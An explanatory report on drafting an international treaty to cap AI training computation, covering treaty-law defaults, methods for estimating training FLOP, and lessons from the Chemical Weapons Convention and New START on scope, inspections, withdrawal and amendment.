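# Designing a treaty to limit AI computation: prohibited activity, covered entities, inspections, duration and amendment

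## What a treaty must specify and how AI computation is counted

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit artificial intelligence by limiting the computation that goes into it. Developers train today's AI models by using a cluster of chips to process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. The biggest training runs use thousands of specialised chips at once and generally produce the most capable models. People who fear a catastrophe from still more capable models have proposed that states cap the size of training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

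Treaties to limit AI computation exist so far only as drafts. The fullest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI. The draft would forbid new training runs above a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations.

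### From states to companies

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification is not bound by it until it ratifies, but must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It becomes a State Party once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. A State Party must carry out the treaty in good faith and across its whole territory, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

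A treaty does not bind companies directly, and companies do most of the large-scale AI training. States therefore make promises to one another, and each state then passes laws that bind the people and firms within its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues use a single clause in which each party agrees not to conduct oversized training runs and not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to conduct them. If a laboratory in Texas starts such a run, it breaks American law, provided Congress has passed the law, and the United States breaks the treaty if it lets the run go ahead.

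In the United States, a "self-executing" treaty has the force of law without further action by Congress, according to an Emory Libraries research guide, while other treaties need implementing legislation. A ban that depends on permits, inspectors and fines would almost certainly need such legislation.

The drafters of a compute treaty have these questions to answer:

- What is forbidden? The prohibited activity could be a training run above a stated size, the keeping of unmonitored chips, certain kinds of research, or some mixture.
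- Who and what is covered? Covered entities are the states, companies, laboratories and other bodies that carry duties under the treaty or under the laws that put it into effect. The drafters must also pick out the hardware. The smaller the cluster of chips that an owner must declare, the more sites there are to watch.
- Who may inspect, what may they see, and how much notice must they give? A routine inspection is a scheduled or quota-based visit to a declared site. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, where another party suspects a violation.
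- How long does the agreement last? It can run for a fixed term, or indefinitely, or until the parties meet a relaxation condition, which is a stated condition for raising or lifting the limit.
- How does a party leave, and how long must the others wait between its notice and its exit?
- How do the text and the numbers change? An amendment alters the text and normally binds only the states that accept it. A technical change alters a number, a list or a method by some quicker procedure that the treaty itself provides.

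The treaty's main provisions depend on some less conspicuous clauses. Definitions establish what counts as a "training run" or a "cluster". Annexes hold the details that will go out of date soonest. A governing body makes decisions between conferences, a disputes clause provides a way to handle disagreements, and an entry-into-force clause names the states that must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. A compute treaty would be worth little unless that list included the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect many of their numbers to end up outside the main text. They point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

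### When the text leaves a gap

If the drafters forget a question or cannot agree on an answer, general international law supplies a default rule. Most of these rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, which only one of the two states that matter most here has joined. China acceded in 1997, while the United States signed in April 1970 but has not ratified, according to the Convention's entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The United States follows many of the rules anyway. Lawyers at NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, write that the United States generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of customary law, the law that binds states through settled practice. The State Department takes a narrower position, quoted in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), that "many of the provisions" are custom, which leaves room to argue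 about the rest.

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cover amendment. The parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and all of them have the right to take part in the negotiation, but an amendment does not bind a party that declines it. Suppose forty states cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and later vote to cut the cap to 10²³, because better algorithms have made smaller runs more dangerous. If thirty ratify the cut, the new cap applies among those thirty, while the old one still governs their relations with the other ten. A company could then avoid the new cap by moving to one of those ten. Two or more parties may also change the treaty between themselves, so long as the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties' rights and duties stay the same, and the change does not undercut the treaty's purpose. A stricter cap between two rivals would probably pass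 that test, but a looser one would not. The distinction between changing a treaty for everyone and changing it for a few is hard to apply in practice, according to a legal commentary on the Convention, *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties can end or leave a treaty as its terms provide, or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a party withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months, so a party alarmed by a rival outside the treaty could remain bound long after the rival's new data centre was running. The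 paper also reviews a range of earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds none that set out criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Drafters who want a compute limit to lapse when AI becomes safe will therefore have little precedent for that clause.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may end or suspend the treaty. With more parties, the others can end or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the offender. In treaties where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party", any innocent party may also suspend its own performance. A compute cap seems to be such a treaty,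 since one secret run could change every party's strategic calculations. Under the default rule, a single proven violation might therefore release every other party from the cap, so there is good reason to write milder responses into the treaty, as Article 60 allows.

A party may also try to leave because circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that a party might invoke the article if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. That reading may be too generous, because the MIRI draft includes articles on non-parties and states that algorithms are expected to improve. Parties that had signed such a text could hardly call either development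 unforeseen.

A treaty cannot cap computation in states that have not joined, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it creates no obligations for a state without that state's consent. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The parties can still commit to refusing chips to outsiders.

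Article 66 of the Convention provides for conciliation in most disputes over whether an exit was lawful. China entered a reservation to that article when it acceded, and the United States is not a party to the Convention, so the default procedure would be of little use between them.

### Why the drafts count computation

AI chips are used for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which uses the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A training run takes vastly more computation than a single answer, but people ask for so many answers that inference already used most of the world's AI computation by 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A cap on training would in principle leave inference unrestricted, but the same chips do both, so inspectors have to be able to tell which one the chips are being used for.

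The main argument for counting computation is that it requires chips, which are physical objects that governments can find, count and withhold. Engineers can also measure a chip's speed. Chips are expensive too. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100s, a standard AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Algorithms, datasets and trained models are harder to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the supply chain for such chips to very few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. A treaty body that monitored these firms could follow nearly every new AI chip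 from the factory onwards. Chips already sold are harder to track, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

The other reason is that a developer can estimate the computation needed to train a model in advance. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Testing the finished model is too late if the treaty is meant to prevent that model from being built. Computation is a rough proxy for ability, and critics argue that better algorithms and heavier use of inference are making it rougher.

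### Estimating a training run

AI computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give developers two ways to estimate how many FLOP a training run takes.

One starts from the model. For the usual design of language model, a dense transformer, total training computation is roughly

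C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, with repeats counted again. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, costs about twice as much again. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times 3.8 × 10⁹ times 3.3 × 10¹² comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

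The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed the chips actually reach. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the MIRI draft uses that figure to define an H100-equivalent, a common unit for comparing different chips. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 1.33 billion chip-seconds. Multiplying that by 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

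For an inspector the value lies in having both. The developer declares the parameters and tokens, while the chips and hours are things an outsider can check. If the hardware could have done ten times the declared computation, the developer has something to explain. Utilisation is the soft number, but it cannot exceed 100%, so chips multiplied by time and peak speed give a ceiling for a given number format. (The same chip runs faster in lower-precision formats, which raises the ceiling.)

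Two honest estimates of the same training run can still differ. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% and counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The MIRI draft uses either the raw count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a run in 32-bit arithmetic could have a higher total under the draft than under the Commission's rules. The total also depends on which computation is included. If a developer has a model write 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the computation behind all 100. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments, as well as the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one (distillation). Excluding the parent model may be tolerable in a rule that decides who files paperwork, but in a ban it would give developers an obvious way around the limit.

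### Total operations and speed

A treaty can limit the total FLOP used in a training run, or the FLOP/s that a set of chips can perform, whatever the chips are used for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second, its peak speed, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

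The total computation a cluster performs depends on how long it runs as well as how many chips it has. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach those two totals, assuming 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation.

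| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3.4 minutes | 5.6 hours |

Scher and colleagues give about a week for the first entry, assuming that the chips run at nearly full speed. Either way, the limit on speed reinforces the limit on total operations, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need years to break the ban. The lower rows show why a cap on total FLOP is not enough by itself. The owner of 10,000 chips could exceed it in a few days, so the breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and the forbidden result, is too short for anyone to notice and react unless monitors are already on site.

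A limit on computing speed also has drawbacks. It applies to inference as well as training, so a hospital that ran a finished diagnostic model on twenty H100s would have to declare them. It also gives owners a reason to split one large cluster into many small ones linked over a network. The MIRI definition of a cluster therefore includes chips in different places if a fast enough connection joins them or if they work together on the same job.

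## How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private industry

The chemical industry posed the same problem decades before AI did, because private firms own most of the equipment, and equipment that serves ordinary customers can also serve a banned project. Phosgene is a raw material for plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, and a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and now has 193 States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends international inspectors into private factories to check that nobody is making chemical weapons.

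### A ban by purpose, with lists attached

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons by their intended use and does not list specific chemicals. Any toxic chemical counts, and so does any ingredient for making one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only if the types and quantities fit the purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical attack, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A waterworks may therefore store tonnes of chlorine, while an army that fills shells with chlorine has a chemical weapon. A laboratory may keep a few grams of ricin for cancer research, but half a tonne would be hard to justify.

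Nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison, because the definition is so broad. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that epibatidine, a frog toxin deadlier than the nerve agent VX, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Epibatidine is not on any of the convention's lists, but that made no legal difference, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), because any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity.

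A ban that depends on purpose is hard to verify because inspectors cannot observe purpose. Police forces may hold CS, the common tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Laboratories have confirmed CS in samples that Ukraine collected along the front line, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). States must declare which riot control agents they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW cannot verify that a given stock is only for policing.

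The convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules, to tell inspectors where to look:

- Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol is one.
- Schedule 3 holds chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which have served as weapons or could do so, and which industry may make in bulk.

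The schedules determine what firms must report, which sites inspectors visit and, for Schedule 1, how much anyone may make. They are expressly not a definition of chemical weapons.

A treaty that only capped training computation would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of listed chemicals without Article II, which defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. If a developer found a way to build the feared system with 10²³ operations, a cap of 10²⁴ would not forbid it, whereas a new nerve agent is illegal from the day someone makes it as a weapon. Drafters could add a purpose clause, such as a ban on any attempt to build superintelligence by whatever means. But purpose would be harder to judge than it is for tear gas, which the convention allows for policing and bans as a method of warfare. The same chips, data and code can produce a commercial assistant or a step towards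 something more dangerous, and the developer may not know in advance which it will get. The treaty would therefore still have to rely mainly on the cap.

### From the treaty to the factory

Article VII requires each State Party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. The state must set criminal penalties for violations and apply them to its own citizens abroad. It must also set up a National Authority to communicate with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article VI, the state collects figures from its chemical firms and declares them to the OPCW every year.

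In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 applies the convention to private companies and individuals. The act makes it a federal crime for any person to develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, and it closely follows the convention in defining chemical weapons by purpose. The Commerce Department collects the industry declarations. If a plant owner refuses to let inspectors in, the government has to obtain a search warrant, because the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The convention allows a state to take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it grants access.

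Congress passed the act about eighteen months after the convention took effect. Until then, the United States was a party to the convention but had no law requiring its firms to report. Many training runs could start and finish during a gap that long, so the drafters of a compute treaty might require each state to have its law in place before ratifying.

The act also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the country. Article IX of the convention requires every party to permit challenge inspections and includes no such veto, so a refusal could be legal under US law and still breach the treaty. Governments increasingly treat their leading AI laboratories as national security assets, so a legislature asked to implement a compute treaty would probably want the same exception. Other states would have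 reason to insist that the treaty prohibit that exception.

A criminal law based on purpose can also reach further than intended. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 act against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on another woman's car door, doorknob and mailbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover such a local crime. A ban with a numerical threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, is less prone to this problem because local crimes of this kind don't involve that much computation.

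Other countries have relied more on licences. The Australian Government (1994) made it an offence to produce listed chemicals except as a permit allows, and a separate offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. Both offences would be easy to apply to a data centre.

### Which plants count

Schedule 1 chemicals have the tightest rules. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It must make them at a single small facility, apart from production of up to 10 kg a year at other approved sites. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it.

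For everything else, the convention sets one annual quantity above which a site must be on the declaration and usually a higher one above which inspectors may come:

| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
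| Schedule 2: ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, whole site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, single plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The last two rows cover factories that handle no listed chemical in quantity. They are included because a plant that makes a phosphorus-based pesticide, for example, has much of the equipment and skill needed to make a nerve agent. A compute treaty would need the same approach, since a cluster that only runs trained models could quickly switch to training new ones.

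However, the quantities in the table mostly measure what a plant made or expects to make, not what it could make, so a factory that goes idle may no longer have to be declared. A treaty that counts chips avoids this weakness because it counts 10,000 chips even when they are switched off.

Any threshold gives firms a reason to split production among sites that each stay just below it. The convention partly addresses this by also requiring each state to report how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical the whole country produced, imported and exported, with trade broken down by partner country. The OPCW can then compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. The same check should work better for AI chips, because the few companies that make them could supply sales records as an independent count.

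The Convention's trade rules also give states outside it a reason to join. Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties, and since 2000 the same rule has applied to Schedule 2 chemicals. Anyone selling Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party must obtain a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. Restricting trade in chips would give a compute treaty more leverage than restricting trade in most chemicals gave the Convention, provided that all the states that host chip makers joined.

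### Routine inspections

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 other chemical factories. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its Director-General warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from reaching the 2026 figure.

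At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors compare records with the declaration, look at storage areas, pipework and the outside of reaction vessels, and take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. No Schedule 2 or lower-risk site may receive more than two routine inspections a year. A country's sites in the Schedule 3 and unlisted categories may together receive at most 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5% of the number of declared sites if that is lower. In a country with 1,000 such sites, each would therefore be inspected at most once every fifty years on average.

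Occasional visits can work for chemistry because chemicals leave traces. In August 2025, eight months after the Assad government fell, the OPCW visited a Syrian site where a sample tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. By contrast, a chip that has finished an illegal training run looks the same as one that has not, and the logs belong to the owner. The convention's regime for Schedule 1 facilities, which combines inspections with instruments installed on site, is a better model for large clusters.

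The inspectorate also depends on money from the states it inspects. About €20 million, a quarter of the OPCW's annual budget, had not arrived by late November 2026, and the Director-General asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution by October, an arms expert said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Under the convention, states with chemical weapons normally pay for the verification of their own stocks, which partly remedies the problem. A compute treaty could extend this rule by having owners of large clusters pay for their own monitors.

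Routine inspections only reach sites that a state has declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the stockpile it declared. The OPCW kept reporting that the declaration was incomplete, but its inspectors could not search the country on their own authority. Documents and interviews obtained since the government fell have confirmed that Syria deliberately left out important parts of its programme. More than 100 locations may have had some role in the programme.

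### Challenge inspections

The convention's answer to hidden sites is the challenge inspection, which any party can demand at any place in another party's territory. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls it the convention's most significant feature. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The requesting state writes to the Director-General and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It identifies the site, the provision it thinks the other state has breached, and the information behind its suspicion.
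2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
3. The Director-General sends the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry into the country.
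4. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It has 24 hours to accept the requested boundary or propose a wider one, and 36 hours to bring the team to the site.
5. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they have 72 more hours to negotiate, after which the host's version stands. Meanwhile the inspectors may sample air, soil and waste water outside the boundary and check departing vehicles.
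6. The host must grant access inside the site no later than 108 hours after the team's arrival. Declared chemical plants get far less time, about 27 hours.
7. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The final report follows within 30 days, and the Council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right.

The blocking rule in step 2 is worth copying because a powerful state can stop an inspection only if 31 governments vote against it within 12 hours. Under an ordinary voting rule, where a majority must approve the inspection, the state would need only enough allies to prevent that majority.

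The convention's deadlines would be too slow for AI. Inspectors can take 120 hours from giving notice to gaining access to an undeclared site. An owner of 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 55 hours and delete the evidence before inspectors got in. The vehicle log would record a lorry full of chips leaving the site, but it would miss a finished model sent over a network. A version of these inspections for compute, such as the one in the MIRI draft, has to secure the site's data connections and computer logs as well as its gates.

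Access is also negotiable once the team is inside. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. But it must allow as much access as it can, and if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

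These rules protect trade secrets well in a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental. In a data centre, inspectors come to examine the computers, so a host could hide everything by logging the computers off. The restricted sample test is a more promising precedent. It shows whether listed chemicals are present and reveals nothing else about the product. The equivalent for AI would be a device or procedure that reports whether a workload exceeded the permitted computation without revealing the model, the data or the code. Chemists already had such tests when the convention was written, but a compute treaty would depend on engineers building them.

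No State Party is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the twenty-nine years since the convention took effect. Arms control specialists usually explain this by the political risk, since a request is a public accusation and the accused state can respond with one of its own. The accuser must also hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its spies or satellites. If inspectors arrive after several days and find nothing, they will seem to have cleared a state that may be guilty.

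States also have less confrontational options. They can ask another state for clarification, which it must provide within ten days. Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits to identify chemicals from the battlefield. In Syria, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible for chemical attacks (International Peace Institute, 2017).

Defenders of the procedure reply that each party's right to demand an inspection of another can deter violations even if nobody has used it. It may have deterred others, but it did not deter Syria, which hid part of its programme for eleven years. The OPCW secretariat cannot step in where governments do not. The Director-General said in March 2026, about the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan, that it had no authority to act on its own initiative. A compute treaty could give its inspectorate that authority,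 so that inspections would not depend on one government accusing another. States with the most advanced laboratories would be most likely to object.

### Leaving the convention and changing it

The convention has no end date. A party may withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the convention's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but nobody has the power to reject its reasons.

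The convention's ninety-day notice period for withdrawal is less dangerous than the same period would be in a compute treaty. The convention obliges parties to destroy their chemical weapons and to destroy or convert the plants that made them, so a state that leaves has to rebuild. A state that left a compute treaty would still have its chips and could pass the cap within days. The notice period would be the only delay, unless the treaty had also kept the chips in monitored sites or limited how many each party could gather.

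Article XV provides a slow route and a fast one for changing the Convention. An amendment to the main text needs a special conference, which meets only if at least a third of the parties support it. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour and none against, so any party can block the amendment. Once every state that voted in favour has ratified it, the amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained, unlike under the Vienna Convention's default rule.

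The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fast route for administrative and technical changes to its annexes, including all changes to the schedules. The Director-General evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes. If a party objects, the Conference of all the parties decides at its next session, by two-thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus. The change takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a comparable procedure. The drafters excluded the challenge inspection rules from the fast route, presumably so that nobody could weaken or toughen them without every party's consent.

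The parties used the fast route for Novichoks, a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents. In March 2018 Russian operatives used one in the English city of Salisbury, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, according to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two groups of these chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia then proposed its own list. Neither proposal passed automatically for lack of objections, so both went to the Conference, which adopted them by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

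Schedule 1 gained four entries. Three describe families of molecules by their structure, with side chains of up to ten carbon atoms, so changing a chain's length within that range does not take a chemical off the list. The fourth covers a single compound. The text does not use the word "Novichok".

Even the fast route for amending the annex took twenty months from the first proposal. The delay did limited harm because Article II already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon, and the new entries added declarations, production limits and inspections. Under a compute cap, the number in the annex would define what is banned, so during a twenty-month delay developers could lawfully train systems that everyone already agreed were too dangerous.

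An AI treaty's limits would also be harder to change quickly. Adding a nerve agent with no commercial use to the convention's list cost the chemical industry almost nothing, yet consensus still required Russia's agreement. Lowering a cap on computation from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations could close whole lines of business, and under the convention's rule a two-thirds vote could impose the cut on the United States or China over its objection. Either country would probably demand a veto before joining.

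## How New START limited and inspected two rivals

New START, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from February 2011 to February 2026. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague in April 2010, and the US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Because the treaty had only two parties, no majority could outvote either of them. Neither government was willing to rely on the other's own count of its weapons, and the United States and China would probably start with the same distrust on AI.

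### The limits

The *New START Treaty* gave both sides seven years to get below three ceilings covering land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons, and the warheads on all of them. A missile counted as "deployed" if it was in a working launcher, and a bomber counted as deployed unless it was a test aircraft or at a repair or production plant. The table compares the ceilings with the totals each side declared for the day the treaty took effect, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*.

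| What the treaty counted | Ceiling | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Under New START's equal ceilings, the United States had to take 182 missiles and bombers out of deployment, while Russia could have added 179. Both countries met the February 2018 deadline. A ceiling on the number of AI chips a country may hold would cause the same argument over unequal cuts, because the country with more chips would have to give up more.

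Negotiators originally planned to limit only deployed missiles and bombers and their warheads. They added the ceiling of 800 to keep either side from "breaking out", according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate. A party could otherwise have built up a reserve of launchers and loaded them all at once. The ceiling also counted empty launchers and bombers under repair, so a party with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could keep only 100 spare launchers and bombers. A compute treaty would need to count chips in warehouses for the same reason.

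New START did not limit missiles or warheads in storage. Stored missiles mattered less than stored warheads because a missile needs a launcher, and the parties also banned systems for rapid reloading, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Each country probably has more than 5,000 warheads in total, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, and both could have put some of the stored ones back on missiles that had room for them.

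### What counted as a warhead

Earlier treaties counted warheads differently. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. If the number for a type was eight, every missile of that type counted as eight, even one that carried four. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 let each side use its own method. New START applied one rule to both sides and counted the warheads actually on each missile.

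Counting the warheads actually on each missile is more accurate than assigning each missile a fixed number, but harder to check. Under a fixed number, a satellite that can count silos provides most of the information needed, while an actual count requires someone to inspect the missile in person.

The same choice arises with training computation. Inspectors could count the operations a cluster's hardware could perform at full speed. Under that rule, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, even if they only answered customers' questions, and almost no large data centre could operate. Counting the operations the chips actually performed would be fairer, but a party could do so only while it had access to logs or monitoring devices.

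New START kept a fixed rating for bombers, counting each as one warhead however many it could carry. A country with 1,500 warheads on missiles and 50 bombers that can each carry 16 nuclear weapons would have a treaty total of 1,550, exactly at the ceiling, but could deliver 2,300. If it then replaced 50 single-warhead missiles with 50 more of these bombers, its treaty total would still be 1,550, but it could deliver 3,050.

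*The “New START” Agreement*, a critique from the New Paradigms Forum, argued that this rule made it unclear whether the treaty would reduce deployed warheads at all. The US government's analysis gives two reasons for the rule. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. Bombers are also too slow for a surprise first strike, and the negotiators regarded them as less dangerous than missiles. They therefore chose the discount deliberately, and it gave both sides a reason to prefer bombers.

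Exemptions in a compute treaty, like the European Commission's exemption for "parent" models, would likewise attract work to whatever was exempt. They would be worthwhile only if the exempt work were less dangerous.

### Tracking the weapons

Within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, the two governments exchanged data on their forces. Missiles and bombers carried unique identifiers, and each side had to report changes to keep the shared database current. The parties could publish total numbers but kept the identifiers and site coordinates confidential.

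The treaty's rules worked together to track a new solid-fuel missile. Its owner had to notify the other side 48 hours before the missile left the factory, which gave the other side time to point a satellite at the gate. Once outside, the missile was subject to the treaty and could be in transit between declared sites for at most 30 days. When a crew took it out of its launcher for maintenance, the owner had five days to report that the missile and launcher were no longer deployed. Inspectors visiting the base could then compare what they found with the database.

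The two sides exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and 19,852 by about 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. That is roughly six a day. Some were minor, such as the one the United States sent whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours.

A chip registry could copy much of this. A chip could become subject to the treaty when it left the packaging plant, before anyone had bought it, and a time limit on shipments would stop owners from keeping chips "in transit" indefinitely. But New START tracked at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, while the world has some 20 million frontier AI chips. Notifications would have to cover whole racks or clusters, and software would have to do most of the checking.

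### Eighteen inspections a year

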